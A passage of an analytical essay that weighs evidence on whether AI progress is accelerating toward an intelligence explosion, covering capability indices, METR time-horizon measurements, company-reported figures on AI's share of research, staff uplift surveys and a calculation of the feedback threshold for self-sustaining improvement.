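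The ECI is based on the logarithm of the odds of success, much like the Elo scale in chess, while the time horizon is based on hours of human work. Both scales are reasonable, so we cannot find out whether capability is "really" exponential by choosing between them. Neither measures how much a gain in capability speeds up AI research, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual one does. If progress suddenly becomes 1.9 times as fast, it does so on any smooth scale, because the conversion between scales is the same just before and just after the change. So if the break in 2024 was real and sharp, it is stronger evidence of acceleration than a gentle upward curve on either chart would be.

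Converting units also doesn't help when two series measure different things. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking log-perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI applies it to models that have had only their initial training. As Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, this measure hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Anyone who relied on it would have seen stagnation during years when the ECI rose by more than 20 points. The difference came mostly from the later stages of training, which log-perplexity leaves out. (Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.)

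### Tests and general ability

The forum writer also objected that a fast-rising score may reflect only a narrow skill, which is a better objection than the flat line. The Elo rating of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, probably rose faster than Moore's Law from 2014 to 2017, but nobody thinks general intelligence rose with it.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that AI companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals. They can't train on the test questions themselves, but they can pay for new data that looks practically identical, so scores rise steeply wherever they concentrate their efforts. Lambert concluded in 2025 that capabilities in the measured domains "aren't accelerating, they're continuing". Epoch's data do show a faster pace, but his explanation could apply to that too, because the Epoch Capabilities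 Index (ECI) combines benchmarks of this kind.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to tasks outside programming, such as self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but at very different levels.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new METR results for public models on longer, more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, the training method behind many recent gains, works best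 when a computer can check the answer.

Naam finds an even larger gap in company data on real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, he puts the time horizon at about 16 minutes for research tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while estimates from the ECI would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because an expert who knows a project works much faster than the newcomers METR hires. Naam also argues that the gap is growing. Performance on real work is still improving quickly, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026.

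The forum writer was therefore wrong to call progress slow on tasks that a computer can check. The latest results on tasks that need judgement still give some support to the case against an explosion. But this argument is different from the claim that there has been no fast exponential growth, and it will fail if AI's judgement improves as its programming did.

The writer also objected that a theory of sudden take-off is compatible with almost any current level of AI performance. This is the same as the objection to hidden thresholds, and capability scores cannot resolve it.

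### When the tests are too easy

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. If the model completes nearly all the tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent somewhere beyond the longest ones, and many different curves fit almost equally well.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how quickly the uncertainty in these estimates grows. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice the 6 hours estimated for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The new model might therefore have been no better than GPT-5.2, or eleven times better. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

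In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On those tasks, a model with a true time horizon of 30 hours would look much the same as one with 100 hours. If time horizons had started doubling every two months instead of every four after May, the chart could hardly have shown it, so the lack of visible acceleration there is almost no evidence against a real one.

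METR has now added longer tasks, which helps, but only temporarily. If time horizons double every four months, tasks eight times as long cover only one more year of progress. A 128-hour task takes a professional more than three working weeks, and METR would need several people to attempt it.

The ECI has a similar problem, because a benchmark that the best model has almost fully solved can't show whether the next model is slightly or vastly better, although Epoch can add harder benchmarks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that the best models solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that, less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version of FrontierMath's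 hardest tier and Epoch declared that tier saturated.

### Faster growth without stronger feedback

AI progress could also speed up without AI contributing to it, because companies have rapidly increased their inputs. In the model used earlier for growth near a threshold, technology's growth rate settles at a/(1 − F), where a is the contribution of outside inputs and F is the feedback strength. This rate doubles if a doubles. It also doubles if F rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and a stays the same. The score is the same in both cases, but only the increase in F brings the threshold closer.

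Steady growth in a capability score doesn't rule out stronger feedback. If feedback rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while the contribution of inputs halves, the score grows at the same rate.

Inputs to AI development have grown, with rising revenue paying for more computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026 up to when he wrote. Lambert argued in 2025 that progress was too closely correlated with computing power to be a self-sustaining feedback loop. This correlation is a reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because better AI also brings in more revenue to spend on computing power.

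New training methods are another rival explanation, especially for 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gains of 2025 largely to such methods, not to larger training runs. A new method can produce a temporary burst of growth. For example, if a company raises the share of its training compute used for reinforcement learning from 2 per cent to 50 per cent, the compute used for reinforcement learning grows 25-fold even if the total stays fixed. After that, it can grow little faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no such slowdown by September 2026, which counts slightly against a short burst, though the forecast covers another year.

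The most recent evidence of acceleration comes from METR, which examined internal Anthropic data from August to October 2026. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

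The acceleration has other possible causes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

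The data also leave some doubt about whether the pace changed or the scores jumped once. Anthropic's earlier trend, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year on its own index. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of schedule, but Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it. With public models alone, one could describe this as a single step at Mythos followed by the old rate. The case for a lasting change of pace depends on unreleased models, of which METR included three that were better than any the public had seen, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

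Epoch's steady index and Anthropic's rising pace are therefore compatible. One company can speed up while catching up with the leaders, and its best models can stay out of the public scores for months. The ECI is good at detecting an acceleration that began across the industry a year or more ago, but poor at detecting one that began this autumn inside a single laboratory.

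## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI that speeds up AI research, so the best place to look for early signs of one is inside the companies that do this research. They have used their own models heavily since 2025. In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this use has not brought a runaway process near. He estimated that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

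### Heavy use and steady progress

Naam accepts that AI is already improving itself, but he places self-improvement on a scale. At the modest end, AI makes human researchers more productive. Further along, it works more independently but still meets diminishing returns. At the far end, returns increase, and self-improvement accelerates until it produces superintelligence. He sees real progress at the modest end but doesn't expect the far end without a major conceptual breakthrough.

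The argument is strongest when it compares how much of the work AI does with the progress this is supposed to speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's software before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. Over the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) kept rising at a steady pace. The acceleration of 2024, which Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links to the release of reasoning models, came before AI did much of the research. If AI's share of the work can rise this much without changing the pace, then either each increase in help adds little or something else is slowing progress by about as much.

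Diminishing returns would explain the pattern. In Naam's reasoning, each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up in research, while further progress takes exponentially more computing power and money. This summary comes from *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on Noahpinion, the blog that published his essay.

Naam also shows how far AI is from working alone. OpenAI sorted its internal research tasks by how long a person would need for them. On tasks of under 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Their 80 per cent time horizon, about a quarter of an hour, was no longer in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. A fully automatic research loop would have to string together work that takes people weeks or months. (OpenAI's newer figures look less flat, since success on tasks of two to four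 hours doubled between March and October.)

The argument's weak point is timing. AI's role grew fastest in 2026. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 1 per cent of the company's AI research in March and 26 per cent in August, as the Greek technology site InfoCom reported in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). New research takes months to reach a released model, because people must test an idea, train a model with it and check the result. Public scores up to September therefore mostly reflect research in which AI played a much smaller part. They are good evidence that AI help in 2025 did not double the pace of progress, but weak evidence about the effect of AI help in autumn 2026.

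### What the companies publish

Most figures on AI's role in research come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measured themselves.

| Measure | Figure | Measured by | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic | Research other than coding |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | The value of the extra code |
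| R&D Automation Index: share of AI research that Claude leads, with people supervising | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Whether research goes faster |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic | How much a better decision speeds up research |
| Success without help on research tasks of under 15 minutes | 86% in early to mid-2026 | OpenAI | Projects that take weeks |
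| Share of research computing that goes to internal coding agents | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI | The share itself |

None of these figures is a speed. Code is the easiest to count, but its meaning depends on what else the work involves. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the amount of code only so far. If coding used to take half of people's time, for example, the limit is a doubling. An eightfold rise would mean that coding had taken seven eighths of their time, which seems too much even for engineers. So either AI speeds up the rest of the work too, or engineers now merge code that nobody would have bothered to write before. (Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his model.)

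The R&D Automation Index is just as hard to convert into a speedup. If the 26 per cent of research that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would run 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because AI leads or collaborates on more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, according to Naam. It could also be smaller, because people still supervise the work, and the same Anthropic chart shows no tasks that AI completed autonomously.

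OpenAI's hundredfold increase may be less dramatic than it sounds. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so coding agents must have started those six months using 1 per cent of research computing or less. By July their share could have been 5 per cent or 80 per cent, and that difference matters a great deal for the strength of the feedback.

Companies also test models on research problems and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Cunningham and colleagues describe these results as mixed. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they often fail at complex debugging.

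### Felt speed and measured speed

Companies also ask their staff about uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's speed or output. The best reason to distrust the answers is a trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), which randomly selected the tasks on which developers could use AI. The developers took longer on those tasks, yet believed AI had made them faster.

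The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, so it is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions new data on how AI "accelerates software developers". In May 2026 METR published a survey in which technical workers estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This is consistent with AI tools having become more useful, but the survey records what people believe about their gains, and the trial showed that such beliefs can be wrong.

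Anthropic staff's estimates of their uplift from AI have risen quickly. In one earlier survey, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 times, a figure that the LessWrong user wunan discounted because of METR's trial (*wunan's shortform*). In April 2026, the figure was about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. By October, staff with access to the most capable internal model reported about 12 times, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

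If people always overstated their uplift by the same factor, the rise from 4 to 12 would still be a true tripling, but nobody knows whether they do. The surveys also covered different groups and used different methods. Infobae reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, partly because the polls were informal and staff put little effort into answering them.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. According to METR (2026), the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR thought the argument left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated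 R&D" section* notes that the risk report also relied heavily on evidence outsiders can't see, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up each person would overstate the gain for the company. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the work as a whole gets done only about 1.8 times as fast.

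### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That is close to the 1.9-fold acceleration METR found for Anthropic as a whole, though the half-and-half split is only an illustration. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3.

Anthropic's own estimates had been rising towards this figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they rose from at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. These estimates are updates of one measurement, so they aren't independent evidence.

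METR's central estimate is that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase. AI alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is only just compatible with Anthropic's earlier report of no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. At the top of the 95 per cent interval, where progress is 2.8 times as fast, AI alone would make it about 2.4 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

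Outsiders are least able to check the 80 per cent. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the cause could still be new methods, better data or larger staffs rather than AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to read it. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

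So Naam's premise that progress has not sped up is probably out of date for at least one leading company. His conclusion could still be right, because the pace can double without a self-sustaining loop. In the earlier growth model, strengthening the feedback from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the pace but leaves the feedback below one, the threshold for such a loop. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. According to Noahpinion, their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

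The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite by comparing AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem within about three years. He thinks both fields reward persistence on many fairly easy problems. If so, AI's performance on short tasks in 2026 is a poor guide to what it can do in 2027. But Patel's comparison is weakest on checking results, because a proof is much easier to check than a claim that a new training method will work at full scale.

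Several forecasters, including Christiano and the AI Futures Project, moved their predicted dates earlier after METR's report, as Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. These forecasters were reacting to the same measurements, so their revisions are not additional evidence of acceleration.

### A 9 per cent return against a 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the loop is. They ask how much more productive research becomes when AI gains one ECI point, and compare the answer with what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

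- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given capability, has roughly tripled every year. So has the total research effort of people and chips. A 1 per cent rise in effort therefore eventually brings about 1 per cent more efficiency, a return of 1.
- **The gain in capability.** Across past models, 1 per cent more computing power goes with about 0.065 more ECI points. The paper assumes that 1 per cent more efficiency has the same effect.
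- **The effect on research.** This is the percentage by which one extra ECI point raises research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on it.

The loop sustains itself if each ECI point leads to at least one more. With a return of 1, each point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Research that is 15 per cent more productive eventually makes algorithms 15 per cent more efficient, which adds another point.

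To estimate the actual effect, the paper starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no conclusive evidence of any uplift then. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between the two releases Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview. The paper therefore estimates that productivity grows by 9 per cent per point, the rate at which it quadruples over 16 points.

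At that rate, each point adds a little over half a point more, which adds roughly another third of a point, and so on. This feedback more than doubles the effect of an outside push, such as a larger budget, but it doesn't keep progress accelerating without one. To average 15 per cent over the 16 points, the uplift would have to be nearly 12 times. The October polls reached 12, but with models that must be several points ahead of Opus 4.8. Over 20 points, the threshold is an uplift of about 22 times.

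The return to research matters as much as the uplift, and published estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The next table keeps the assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's assumption) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

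With the highest estimate, 9 per cent is above the threshold, which reverses the conclusion. That combination may be too generous, because efficiency could be growing faster as a result of companies putting in more effort. If effort grew sixfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold in the last row would be 12 per cent.

The 9 per cent is also an average over a year or more in which AI tools changed greatly, but the threshold depends on the return on the latest point. The next table shows what that return would be if the same total uplift had arrived later.

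| Total uplift over 16 points | Spread evenly | Return rising steadily from zero | All in the last 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 2 times | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| 4 times | 9% | 17% | 35% |

Research had already passed the 15 per cent threshold by the end if the fourfold uplift is real and the return rose steadily from zero. If the true uplift is 1.4 times, the low end of METR's survey, research was still below the threshold, even if all the gains came in the last four points.

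However, research effort includes chips as well as people, so it rises by less than personal uplift. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people contribute a third of the effort, making them four times as productive raises the total only 1.6 times, or 3 per cent per point. The loop would then need to be about five times stronger, which is the lower end of Naam's range. Much of the difference between his pessimism and the paper's finding that the loop falls just short can therefore come from how one treats a single self-reported number.

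Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't conclude that the threshold is far away. Two of them write in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

They also give reasons why the loop might stay weak. AI's contributions to optimising algorithms may quickly run into diminishing returns. Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help, since past improvements have helped big training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would eventually stop helping without more chips, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would stagnate however productive its researchers became.

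### Measurements that would make silence informative

The calibration shows which missing figures matter most. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances it produces. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, some of which concern human oversight of the research rather than its speed. The measurements below come from these two papers, and each is listed with the result that would support an absence argument.

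| Measurement | Result that would count against a nearby threshold |
|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | No faster fall, although AI does far more of the research |
| Share of research spending that goes to running AI agents | A small share that hardly grows |
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | Little change in how long each kind of work takes |
| Trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on research tasks | Little gain from a clearly better model |
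| Managers' estimates of progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both | Little gain from more researchers without more chips |

Measuring spending on AI agents would be especially useful, because Cunningham and colleagues' model links it to the threshold. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. If companies spend efficiently, a point raises total research effort by that percentage multiplied by the agents' share of research spending. For the increase to reach 15 per cent, the agents' share would have to be at least half on the higher estimate. On the lower one, even a share of 100 per cent would fall just short. With a return to research of 2.1, the necessary share falls to between a quarter and a half.

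If the model is right, a reliable report that agents account for 5 per cent of research spending would therefore be good evidence that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. No such figure exists. OpenAI's hundredfold increase covers only part of research computing and doesn't show the starting or final level.

Trials could test the weakest link directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning researchers more or less capable models. At the threshold, a model five points better would have to make research about 2.2 times as productive. Even a fairly small trial should detect an effect that large, so a gain of only 10 or 20 per cent would be strong evidence that the threshold had not been reached. The trial would have to cover whole research projects, because a five-point improvement might double coding speed without speeding up the rest of the work.

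Benchmarks on research tasks are cheaper, and companies already publish many of them. Chan and colleagues warn that these benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and that models soon solve nearly all the tasks. Rising scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

Another problem is that companies choose which results to publish. They like to announce strong results, which help with marketing and recruitment, and may leave out weak ones. They might also withhold a very strong result, since evidence that AI does better without people could alarm the public. An outsider who hears of no such result therefore can't safely conclude that none exists. Goldberg's friend reasoned this way when he assumed the newspapers would have told him if poverty were falling.

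Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the more sensitive figures confidentially to governments and perhaps publishing them as industry totals. According to InfoCom, a joint paper by Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others goes further, calling for auditors inside the companies and mandatory reports on the share of research that is automated, the pace of progress, research spending and AI's role in high-stakes decisions.

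For an argument from absence to be sound, someone must also say in advance how large a sign to expect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that companies that report such metrics have not proposed levels at which they would limit automation. Without agreed levels, one reader can take 26 per cent as a warning while another takes it as proof that people still do most of the work.

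The reports would also have to be frequent. METR's assessment took 11 weeks. If feedback rose to the threshold over six months, progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast when feedback reached it, and the whole rise could happen between two yearly reports.
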